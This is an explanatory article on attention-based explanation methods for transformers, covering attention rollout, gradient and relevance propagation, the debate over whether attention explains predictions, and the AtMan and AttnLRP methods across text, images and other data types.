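# Attention-based explanation of transformers beyond text and images

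## How transformers read different kinds of data, and how attention is used to explain them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of units called tokens and computes its output by repeatedly mixing information between them, an operation called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Engineers have since applied it to images, audio, time series, tables and gene data, which researchers call modalities. Tokens represent different things in each modality, but the arithmetic barely changes. For example, the speech recogniser in *Transformer with Bidirectional Decoder for Speech Recognition* (2020) uses the same attention equation as the translation model.

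Attention also produces a table of numbers showing how strongly each token drew on every other. These numbers look like an explanation of the output, and Vaswani and colleagues already mentioned easier interpretation as a possible "side benefit". Researchers have since built methods that read or alter the numbers to produce attributions. An attribution is a number for how much one part of the input contributed to one output, and the attributions for a whole input make up a relevance map. Most of these methods were developed on text and images, but their developers often intend them for other data too. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested their method on text and offered it for any task or architecture with self-attention. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) called their method modality-agnostic based on tests with text and with text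 paired with images.

### From input to attention weights

Software first splits the input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (512 in the original model). Attention by itself ignores order, so the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the token's query, key and value.

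To find how much token A draws on token B, the network multiplies A's query by B's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides the sum by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, because large sums would slow down training. The result is the attention score. A function called the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive attention weights that sum to one. Token A's new content is the average of all the values under those weights. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values as the rows of Q, K and V:

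Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose the input is "film was dull" and the network is updating "dull", whose query is (1, 1, 2, 0). Each key has four entries, so the divisor is √4 = 2.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| was | (1, −1, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| dull | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |

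Dividing e² ≈ 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e¹ ≈ 2.72 by their total of 11.11 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The output for "dull" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.24 × (0, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). A heat map of this row would highlight "film", although a person explaining why the review is negative would point to "dull". The output also depends on the values, so if the value of "film" were (0, 0), it would contribute nothing despite its weight of 0.67.

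A real layer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 numbers. The network adds the result to the token's incoming vector (a residual or skip connection), then passes each token separately through a small feed-forward network. Attention weights don't reflect either step. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. A speech recogniser can use it to connect the transcript it is producing to the recording.

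Papers use the word "score" differently. *Transformer with Bidirectional Decoder for Speech Recognition* uses it for the numbers after the softmax, while Deiseroth and colleagues use it for the numbers before. Calling the numbers before the softmax "scores" and those after it "weights" avoids confusion, since weights must sum to one, so lowering a single score raises all the other weights.

### What one token stands for

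Words are a more or less ready-made unit for text. For other kinds of data, designers have to choose a unit, and the choice varies between models even within the same modality. The following choices are common.

| Modality | One token | What a person would want highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A word or a piece of a word | The words that settle the matter |
| Images | A square patch, often 16 by 16 pixels | An object, along its outline |
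| Audio | A frame: a slice of sound lasting a few hundredths of a second | A spoken word, or one sound among several |
| Time series | One time step with all its variables, or a run of steps | An event in a particular variable, and when it happened |
| Tables | The value of one column in one row | The columns that decided the prediction, and in which direction each pushed |
| Gene data | One gene, often with its activity level in a cell | Genes that act together, or a gene that controls another |

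In audio, the entries in the last two columns of the table can differ. Engineers usually convert a recording into a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other, whose cells hold loudness. A frame is one column of that grid and contains all frequencies at once. If a dog barks while a lorry passes, both sounds fall in the same frames, so a relevance map over frames can show when they occurred but can't separate them. A spoken word runs across perhaps twenty frames. As a token, a frame is therefore too coarse in frequency and too fine in time. Some audio models cut the spectrogram into patches instead, which keeps high and low frequencies separate.

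In time series, what an attention map can show also depends on what each token contains. If a token holds one hour's readings from every sensor in a factory, the map can show which hour received attention but not which sensor. Some models instead use one token for each sensor's whole history, which identifies the sensor but not the hour. Image patches, by contrast, are smaller than most of the things people care about. A 224 by 224 pixel image is usually divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a single animal may cover dozens of them.

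Table columns and genes are already units in which people think, but attention weights are poorly matched to the questions people ask about them. The weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a high income lowered the predicted risk of default while a high debt raised it. When two columns carry nearly the same information, a model can draw on either. Biologists often ask about pairs of genes, which requires the full matrix of weights rather than one number per gene. Nobody can glance at a list of thousands of genes and see whether the highlighted ones make sense, the way any reader can tell that "dull" is the right word to highlight.

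### Four families of method

The simplest approach is to read the raw attention weights. Many classifiers add a special token, labelled CLS, whose final vector feeds the classification step. The last-layer weights from this token to all the others, averaged over heads, serve as the relevance map. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) observe in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of transformer reliability, that engineers still rely on such maps for debugging. However, the weights are hard to attribute to individual tokens, because by the last layer each position combines information from several of them.

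Each layer replaces every token's vector with a blend of information from many tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this blending in BERT, a twelve-layer text model, by computing how sensitive each internal vector is to each input token. After the first layer, the original token accounts for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its position. Its share falls to 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the end. An even blend would have given each token less than 2%, since the sentences averaged 58 tokens. In the last two layers, some other token has the largest share at 30% of positions, but a linear mapping could still recover the original token from 93% of the final vectors. A last-layer attention weight on the fourth position therefore applies to a mixture of tokens, in which the fourth token usually has the largest share but far from all of it.

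Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the input. For each layer l they average the heads into one matrix of weights W_l, add the identity matrix I to stand for the residual connection, and halve the sum. Then they multiply the layers together:

A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R = A_L · A_(L−1) · … · A_1

Row i of R estimates how much of each input token has reached position i after L layers. In the example above, the row for "dull" changes from (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) to (0.33, 0.05, 0.62), because half of the vector now comes directly from the token. If 0.3 of the content at the "film" position had come from "dull" one layer earlier, rollout would attribute 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.10, to "dull" along that route. The matrix product sums over all such routes.

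To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In this task it is clear which word matters, such as "key" in "the key to the cabinets". For comparison, they blanked out each token in turn and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct class changed. They then measured the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Across 2,000 test sentences, the average correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. Raw weights did well only in the first layer, at 0.69, before much mixing had taken place.

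That is a large improvement, but on one small model. It almost vanished on a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a pre-trained text model, where raw weights scored 0.09 and rollout 0.13. This test used a different reference, the gradients of the output, and only 100 samples. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from each input token. It did about as well as rollout or somewhat better, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, which makes it impractical for long recordings.

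Rollout spread from text to vision, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) recounts. In both, it assumes that tokens combine linearly, in proportion to the attention weights, and leaves out the values and the feed-forward networks. Mondal and Jagtap blame such omissions for noisy maps on images. They also say that rollout ignores skip connections, which is not quite right, since it represents them with an identity matrix, though at a fixed weight of one half whatever the layer actually does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies the method to input features in a model that predicts a number, and warns that its "propagation" describes the rollout matrix and not exactly how the model's internal vectors change. Generative models need a further correction, because each of their tokens can draw only on earlier ones, which makes rollout concentrate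 relevance at the start of the sequence.

Rollout also gives the same map regardless of which output is being explained. Other methods use gradients to make the map specific to one output. The gradient of an output with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the output would change if the weight rose slightly. Multiplying each weight by its gradient shrinks large weights that don't affect the output. Relevance propagation starts with the output value for one class and works backwards, dividing that value among the inputs of each layer by set rules that keep the total the same down to the tokens.

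The method by Chefer and colleagues in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines the two. For each head, it multiplies the relevance of each weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero. It then averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers as in rollout. This produces a separate map for each class. Mondal and Jagtap report that in a photograph of two dogs where the model names only one, this method isolates the right dog, while rollout highlights both. According to Deiseroth and colleagues, the backward pass takes almost twice as much memory as running the model. Relevance can also be divided incorrectly even when its total stays constant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, point out that under some propagation rules an input with no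 effect can still receive relevance.

Attention manipulation changes the scores while the model runs and measures how the output changes. Cutting the score of "film" in the example from 2 to 0.2 lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.25 and raises the weight of "dull" from 0.24 to 0.55. If the predicted verdict does not change, "film" mattered little in that sentence, however large its weight was. AtMan, the method of Deiseroth and colleagues, suppresses one token at a time in this way. It needs no gradients, but it requires one extra run of the model for every token.

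Papers usually compare these methods with three that do not use attention. LIME hides random parts of the input, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as attributions. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the average change in the output from adding that feature to every possible subset of the other features. Integrated gradients sums the gradient of the output along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the input. All three require researchers to choose how to represent an absent feature in each modality. Zero can represent absence in an image, where it is a black pixel, or in a sound wave, where it is silence, but it cannot do so for blood pressure because a reading of zero would mean the patient is dead.

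### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used, and plausible if it matches what a person would point to. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) stresses that an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful explanation highlights the grass, which looks like a mistake to a person. An explanation that highlights the cow is plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier relied on the grass.

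The usual check on faithfulness is the deletion test. The tester removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest, often step by step, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the explanation is faithful. But a text with parts missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of the change may come from how unusual the input is.

To measure plausibility, people underline words or draw outlines, and their marks are compared with the map. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network to predict such marks from 24 of BERT's attention weights per token. On three text tasks, its predictions matched the annotators' marks better than thirteen established methods did. For hate speech it reached an F1 score (a balance of false alarms and misses, with 1 as the best value) of 0.473, against 0.396 for the best rival.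 Mihaila considers plausibility the more principled standard where people must act on an explanation. That is hard to accept when the purpose is to check a model, because a network trained to imitate annotators can learn which words people tend to mark whether or not the classifier relied on them. Outside text and images, the standard is often unavailable because annotators cannot identify the right features, such as genes, by looking.

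### Whether attention explains anything

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and logical inference. Their main model had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that processes text word by word.

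Neither expectation held up well. In one negative film review, the original weight was highest on "waste". Jain and Wallace moved the weight to other words, chiefly "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01, where 0 means negative. Across the datasets, the average rank correlation between weights and gradients lay between 0.08 and 0.47. It rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that handles each word separately. They suspected the recurrent network caused the weak correlation, because its internal vector for one word already contains information from the others. In hospital notes on patients with diabetes, however, where a few words are decisive, moving the weights did change the prediction.

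Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones for each text independently. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so, unsurprisingly, some other set of weights produces the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

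Wiegreffe and Pinter first fixed all attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets the classifier did practically as well as before (F1 of 0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets could not be used to test claims about attention. They then trained complete models to match the original predictions with weights as different as possible. They found such models, which supports Jain and Wallace, but the alternative weights were poorer. When they imposed these weights on a simple word-by-word classifier for film reviews, it scored 0.700, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal ones. On a second medical dataset, about types of anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well as the originals.

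The remaining disagreement between the two papers depends largely on the kind of explanation one wants. Several plausible explanations can coexist without harm, but someone who wants the one faithful account of what the model used has reason to worry if there are several, as Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge.

Reviews from 2026 are mostly sceptical of raw attention weights as explanations. Mondal and Jagtap conclude that the existence of alternative weights fundamentally undermines raw weights as a causal explanation. Under the heading "Attention Is Not Enough", Sarpong and Commey name rollout and relevance propagation as the methods that have become standard instead. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a general overview, calls the relation between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation an open research question. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring,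 and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes it as contested and adds that the earlier studies mostly used text classifiers and relied on sensitivity measures. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites experiments that intervened on the model and found that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task.

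Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* to every explanation computed after training, on the grounds that nobody trained the model to make that explanation true. They work at Guide Labs, which develops language models with built-in explanations, so they have a stake in the argument.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text, but a proof by Brunner and colleagues covers the attention layers of any transformer. A head's output for one token is a weighted sum of n value vectors, one per token, each with d_v entries. If n exceeds d_v, the vectors cannot all be linearly independent, so some combination of them sums to zero. Adding a small multiple of that combination's coefficients to the weights leaves the output unchanged. Because the weights must also sum to one, there are at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions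 in which they can change without affecting the output. BERT has 64 entries per value vector and accepts 512 tokens, so at full length there are at least 447 such directions. When Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that had no effect on the output, a well-known peak of attention on the marker between sentences disappeared from the middle layers. The objection about detached weights applies here too, because the queries and keys may never produce these alternative weights.

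The proof applies only to sequences longer than a limit set by the size of the attention heads. With heads of BERT's size, the 196 patches of an image exceed this limit, as do the 500 tokens of a ten-second recording at fifty tokens per second. A table with twenty columns stays below it, so its attention weights can usually be determined uniquely from each head's output. Those weights may still misrepresent which columns the prediction depended on.

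## Text and images: suppressing attention to one token at a time

An attention weight shows where a model drew information from, but not whether the output would have been different without it. AtMan (attention manipulation) tests this by suppressing one token at a time. Deiseroth and colleagues built it for large models that generate text, where gradient-based methods tend to run out of memory. They call it modality-agnostic because nothing in the procedure is specific to words or pixels.

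### The algorithm

AtMan explains one chosen output, the target, such as the next word. The model first runs normally, and AtMan records the loss on the target, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the target and grows as the probability falls. AtMan then takes one input token i and multiplies every attention score directed at it by 1 − f, in all layers and all heads. If H_jk is the score with which token j draws on token k, the new score is

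H′_jk = (1 − f) · H_jk if k = i, and H_jk otherwise

Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the score. The model runs again, and the change in loss is the token's attribution:

attribution of i = L(target, with i suppressed) − L(target, unchanged)

A positive value means the target became less likely, so the token had supported it. A negative value means the token had made the target less likely. AtMan repeats this for every token. If the target has several tokens, AtMan averages their losses.

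In the paper's example, the input is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The initial loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. The word "burgers" gets the highest value, 14.2.

A negative f amplifies a token instead. Deiseroth and colleagues amplified tokens in a prompt that mentioned both soccer and math, and could push the continuation towards either topic, so the scores do affect what the model writes.

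AtMan has to act on every layer because skip connections carry a token's content past any single layer. When Deiseroth and colleagues manipulated one layer at a time on a sample of images, no single layer matched the full method, though layers in the second half of the network had more effect.

*AtMan* also argues that its method avoids a common problem with deletion, because it leaves the input and the value vectors unchanged and so never gives the model a text with missing tokens. This is only partly convincing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: it must predict the effects of interventions on the model, and the model's training must have included such interventions. These models were not trained with one token's attention scores cut by 90% in every layer, so their internal state is unusual even though the input is ordinary.

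### Suppressing similar tokens together

Suppressing one token at a time works when the decisive information occurs only once, which is rare in images. If a panda covers thirty patches and AtMan suppresses one, the other twenty-nine still show a panda and the loss hardly changes. On their images, Deiseroth and colleagues found that single-token suppression marked the object only occasionally and often marked a patch at the edge of the picture.

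Their solution is to suppress all similar tokens together. They compare the embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the model, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones:

s_ik = (t_i · t_k) / (‖t_i‖ ‖t_k‖)

When AtMan tests token i, it multiplies the scores directed at each token k by

1 − f · s_ik if s_ik ≥ κ, and 1 otherwise

with κ = 0.7. Token i itself has a similarity of 1 and keeps a tenth of its score, as before. A patch with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28%. At exactly 0.7 a patch keeps 37%, and just below that it keeps everything, so the threshold matters a good deal. AtMan computes the similarities once, from the first layer, and uses them throughout.

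This step improved both precision and recall on images. It relies on similar embeddings meaning similar content, which Deiseroth and colleagues expect because their image model uses a CLIP-type encoder, trained by contrast to place matching images and captions close together. They chose f and κ by trying values on a random sample of OpenImages, the photograph collection on which they later compared AtMan with other methods that had no such tuning.

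### Negative scores

Multiplying a score by 0.1 weakens a token only if the score is positive. Attention scores are products of learned vectors, so they can also be zero or negative. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and −2 have weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The table shows how each token's weight changes when only its own score changes.

| Score | Original weight | After multiplying the score by 0.1 | After adding ln 0.1 to the score |
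|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

Multiplication turns −2 into −0.2, which is a higher score, so the third token's weight rises more than fivefold. AtMan would treat this as suppression even though the head now gives the token more weight. If the token supports the target, the loss may fall, making the token look like evidence against the target. A score of zero doesn't change. In a real model, each token has different scores in hundreds of heads, so the multiplication amplifies it in some heads and suppresses it in others, and the attribution reflects the mixture.

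A related problem is that the effect of multiplying a score depends on where zero lies. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so 4, 2 and 0 produce the same weights as 2, 0 and −2. But multiplying the last token's score to suppress it has no effect in the first set and raises its weight in the second. Adding one fixed vector to all the keys in a layer shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount without changing the model's output, so AtMan can produce different maps for two models that behave identically.

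Deiseroth and colleagues come close to this problem in an appendix. They note that a score of zero still leaves a token with some weight, and that real removal would mean subtracting infinity. Their additive variant is

H′ = H + log(f)

where f is now the fraction to keep. Adding ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 multiplies e to the power of the score by 0.1 before normalisation, whatever the sign, so the weight always falls. In their tests on images, this version did slightly better than multiplication when AtMan suppressed single tokens and slightly worse when it suppressed similar tokens together. They kept multiplication because the logarithm distorts the graded factors for similar tokens. The small differences suggest that negative scores didn't ruin the results on these images. They say little about other models, whose scores may lie differently around zero.

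### Results on questions and photographs

For text, Deiseroth and colleagues used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about 536 paragraphs. Annotators had marked the words that answer each question, on average 3.4 tokens in a paragraph of 153. For images, they used 27,871 photographs from OpenImages and MAGMA, which extends a language model of the same size to accept pictures. They prompted MAGMA with "This is a picture of" and used an outline of the object drawn by a person as the reference.

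Precision in these tests is the share of all relevance that falls inside the marked area. The table gives its mean in per cent.

| Method | SQuAD | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer's method | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Input multiplied by its gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 |

On text, AtMan and the method of Chefer and colleagues score almost the same. AtMan's lead grows to 81.8 against 77.5 in an average of only the middle half of the results, but Chefer's method has slightly better recall over the whole set. AtMan's lead is clearer on images, although a map that spread relevance evenly would score about 56, because the average object fills about 56% of the picture. Recall, the average relevance inside the object's outline relative to the highest value in the map, was low for every method, with 15.7 for AtMan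 and 11.7 for Chefer's. The maps peak on a few patches and give most of the object low relevance.

Rollout's poor results warrant some caution because Deiseroth and colleagues had to adapt the method to generative models by appending the target to the prompt. Rollout then assigned most of the relevance to the last two image patches, possibly because tokens in such models cannot attend to later ones.

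The paper also tested AtMan on BLIP, which has separate networks for the image, the question and the answer, connected by cross-attention. AtMan manipulated only the image network and reached a precision of 64.6, against 59.7 for Chefer's method. With larger versions of MAGMA, AtMan's precision fell slightly, to 64.8 at 13 billion parameters and 63.6 at 30 billion.

AtMan's results were more mixed on harder questions. On 10,000 examples from GQA, a set of questions about relations between objects, it had higher precision than integrated gradients (52.4 against 33.3) but lower recall (24.3 against 27.0). It worked badly when the answer was "yes" or "no". When a model counted two animals in a picture, the useful map was the one for the word "animals" in the text, not the one for the answer "two", so a user has to know which token to ask about.

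All of these tests measure plausibility, because they compare the map with what a person marked. Deiseroth and colleagues chose simple retrieval tasks so that the model would have little choice about which part of the input to use. In such tasks a plausible map is probably faithful too, but that inference is much weaker for a film review or a medical scan.

### Memory and run time

AtMan's biggest practical advantage is its low memory use. On one graphics card with 80 gigabytes, it needed about as much memory as an ordinary run of the model. Chefer's method needed more than twice as much and failed on longer inputs and larger models, because its backward pass has to store the results of every layer. In the code that Deiseroth and colleagues released, the AtMan example for images needs one RTX 3090, a gaming card, while the example for Chefer's method needs an A100, a data-centre card.

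AtMan's drawback is its speed. It took one to three seconds to explain all 144 tokens of an image, roughly ten times as long as Chefer's method, even with 16 suppressed versions running side by side. A text of 1,024 tokens needs 1,024 runs. The runs are independent, so more hardware shortens the wait, and users can reduce the number of runs by suppressing whole phrases. Deiseroth and colleagues split a contract of about 500 tokens into some 50 chunks and needed only 50 runs. When asked which country the contract was based on, the model answered "United States", and AtMan highlighted the clause that mentions Michigan.

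### Modality-agnostic?

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan only on text and on images paired with text, so the claim that it is "modality-agnostic" is a prediction for audio, time series, tables and gene data.

In their appendix, Deiseroth and colleagues argue that AtMan should carry over to BLIP and OFA, another model for images and text. AtMan worked on MAGMA even though MAGMA adds small trained modules, called adapters, to a language model, and these might have scrambled information between positions. They conjecture that skip connections keep each token's information more or less at its own position through the network. BLIP and OFA have the same connections and handle image tokens in a similar way.

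The conjecture is reasonable, and Brunner and colleagues' measurements on BERT partly support it, since the original token usually kept the largest share of the vector at its position. However, the argument is about network designs, so it would justify calling AtMan architecture-agnostic, which the BLIP result also supports. It does not show that the method suits another kind of data, because that depends on other factors.

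AtMan's image results come from data that have already been turned into something like text. In MAGMA, a separate encoder processes the picture first and passes its tokens to the language model, which handles them like words. AtMan acts only in the language model, so good results there don't show much about a network that works on raw measurements from start to finish.

The similarity step is a bigger obstacle because it assumes that tokens with similar embeddings are interchangeable. In a table, a person's salary and income tax carry much the same information, but the two columns may not have similar embeddings, so AtMan could suppress one while the model still gets the information from the other. In a time series, two neighbouring hours may look alike even though the small difference between them matters. The threshold of 0.7 comes from photographs, and each new data type would need its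 own.

The target also has to change when a model predicts a quantity. AtMan measures a fall in probability, but a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand may not include a probability, so the tester has to choose another measure, such as the change in the forecast itself. Some developers also adapt the model. SHAPformer, a forecasting model covered in the section on time series, makes predictions with parts of the input masked out.

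### Comparisons with relevance propagation

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a rival method, contains the most thorough later test of AtMan. The method extends relevance propagation to the parts of attention that earlier versions had skipped. An attention head multiplies weights by values, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. It passes the weights' half back through the softmax with a linear approximation, then splits it equally between queries and keys. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values.

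Achtibat and colleagues used a stricter form of the deletion test. They removed parts of the input from most to least relevant, then repeated the test in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. This area is large for a good explanation and zero for a random one. For questions about a text, they instead counted how often the most relevant token lay in the correct answer, and gave the overlap between the relevance map and the answer in brackets.

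| Method | Photographs (ImageNet) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Next word (Wikipedia) | Questions, Mixtral model | Questions, Flan-T5 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
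| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AtMan does well on question answering, and on Mixtral it has the best overlap of any method. It does badly on photographs and worse than random on film reviews. The likely reason is redundancy. The answer to a factual question often appears only once in a paragraph, but a negative review may contain "dull", "tedious" and "waste", and suppressing any one of them doesn't change the verdict. Achtibat and colleagues used the similarity step only for image models, so it could not help with redundant words in text.

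AtMan did have that defence on images, but it still performed poorly. For two larger image models, the best settings found were full suppression (f = 1) and a similarity threshold of 0.1, far from the original 0.9 and 0.7. With these settings, AtMan scored only 1.58 and 0.09, against 7.17 and 6.06 for AttnLRP. If the settings do not carry over between image models, they are unlikely to carry over to audio or tables.

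Achtibat and colleagues, who developed the winning method, ran these tests, but the comparison looks fair to AtMan because they tuned its settings on part of the data. The tests also confirm that AtMan uses less memory. With a 70-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens of text, methods like AtMan fitted on a machine with four 40-gigabyte cards, and AttnLRP did not. A 2025 review, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, repeats the finding that AttnLRP gave the best results.

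That verdict depends on the test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares relevance propagation with leave-one-out, which removes a single feature and records the change in the output. AtMan approximates the same quantity. With BERT fine-tuned on two sets of film reviews, the older CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better on deletion tests. Deletion tests remove more and more of the input, while leave-one-out puts each token back before removing the next. When several words convey the same message, the two can give very different rankings. So AtMan's failure on film reviews is partly a failure of leave-one-out itself, and approximating it better would not help.

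You et al. also proved that AttnLRP can give different explanations for the same function. Take y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, AttnLRP gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which it then splits equally between x₁ and x₂. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃), AttnLRP gives 12 to x₁ and 6 to each of the others. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every input in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the output zero. AtMan is meant to approximate leave-one-out but loses this consistency when it multiplies scores, as the example of shifted keys shows.

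### Position and negative evidence

Most work since then has tried to repair relevance propagation. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, noticed that earlier versions ignored the vectors that encode a token's position. In a model that adds a position vector P to a content vector E at the input, their method gives the position its proportional share of the relevance R of the sum:

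R(P) = P · R / (P + E + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Newer language models encode position inside every attention layer by rotating the queries and keys, so the method collects a share there as well. A token's final attribution adds the positive relevance of its content and of its position.

The gains are consistent but mostly modest. With the eight-billion-parameter language model LLaMA 3, the main deletion measure rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on ordinary text. In three sizes of the image model DeiT, removing the least relevant patches did about four points less damage on average than with AttnLRP. Removing the most relevant patches first gave a worse result than AttnLRP in half of the comparisons. More surprisingly, relevance from position alone did about as well as AttnLRP. In images, it covered whole objects,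 while AttnLRP picked out scattered patches. Position could matter more for time series, where the timing of an event is often part of what people want explained.

Researchers also disagree about how strictly relevance propagation should keep total relevance constant. *HiLRP* (2026) measured how much of the total is preserved in image transformers and found 0.29 for AttnLRP and 0.82 for CP-LRP, though AttnLRP's maps matched objects better. Achtibat and colleagues accept AttnLRP's loss in exchange for an accurate rule. The softmax produces equal weights even when all scores are zero, and they assign that part of the output to a hidden constant rather than to any token. Their maps can still rank patches, but the values can't be read as shares of the prediction.

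Many image methods also discard evidence against a class. BiCAM, the method in *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026), keeps this evidence. It multiplies each patch's value vector by the gradient of the class output and by the patch's attention weight, then adds the results over all heads in the last two thirds of the layers. A negative product means that the patch lowered the output for that class. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM marks the elephant as support and the zebra as counter-evidence when explaining the elephant class, and does the reverse for the zebra class.

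On ImageNet, BiCAM's deletion result was 0.382, against 0.369 for AGCAM, the best rival in the test, and 0.269 for rollout. On pictures with several kinds of object the lead was larger, 0.463 against 0.427. Su and Luo did not compare BiCAM with AttnLRP or AtMan. Before using the attention weights, BiCAM divides the scores by 2, which flattens the weights. The model itself does not do this. When Su and Luo used the model's actual weights, the overlap with human outlines fell from 0.370 to 0.105, while the deletion result fell only from 0.463 to 0.447. Dividing the scores therefore made the maps far more plausible but hardly more faithful to the model.

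### Explaining long answers

In AtMan's original examples, the model generates only a word or two. Current models write long chains of reasoning, and a conclusion may depend on the prompt only through sentences the model itself wrote. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph of how each generated token depends on the prompt and on earlier output, then traces the influence back to the prompt. Any of five existing methods can be used to calculate the links. With the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families of language models, adding the graph improved on the methods alone in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems, the average gain was 16%.

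Models that also take images are harder to explain, because a model may write "blue" before "sky" simply because the words often appear together, without using the picture. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) argues that attention maps miss how text and image interact, and that gradient methods mix up the two sources. It proposes EAGLE, a black-box method that finds the image regions that led to any chosen words and estimates how much each word depended on the picture or on the preceding text.

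*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a more careful deletion test for such models. The test blurs the selected image regions instead of blacking them out, and re-encodes the altered image at each step. It keeps the model's written reasoning fixed, because the attribution has to explain it, and removes tokens in at most 20 groups to save time.

### AtMan in use

AtMan has stayed in commercial use longer than its results on deletion tests might suggest. Aleph Alpha first offered it in its Luminous language models, according to The Decoder's *German AI startup cracks chatbot black box*. The company's documentation still presents it as the basis of its explanations for text and images. Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* describes how customers can also use it to steer a model. In one example, the prompt says that Lucas likes soccer and basketball, and the model writes that he will play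 soccer today. When the customer suppresses "soccer", the model writes that he will play basketball instead.

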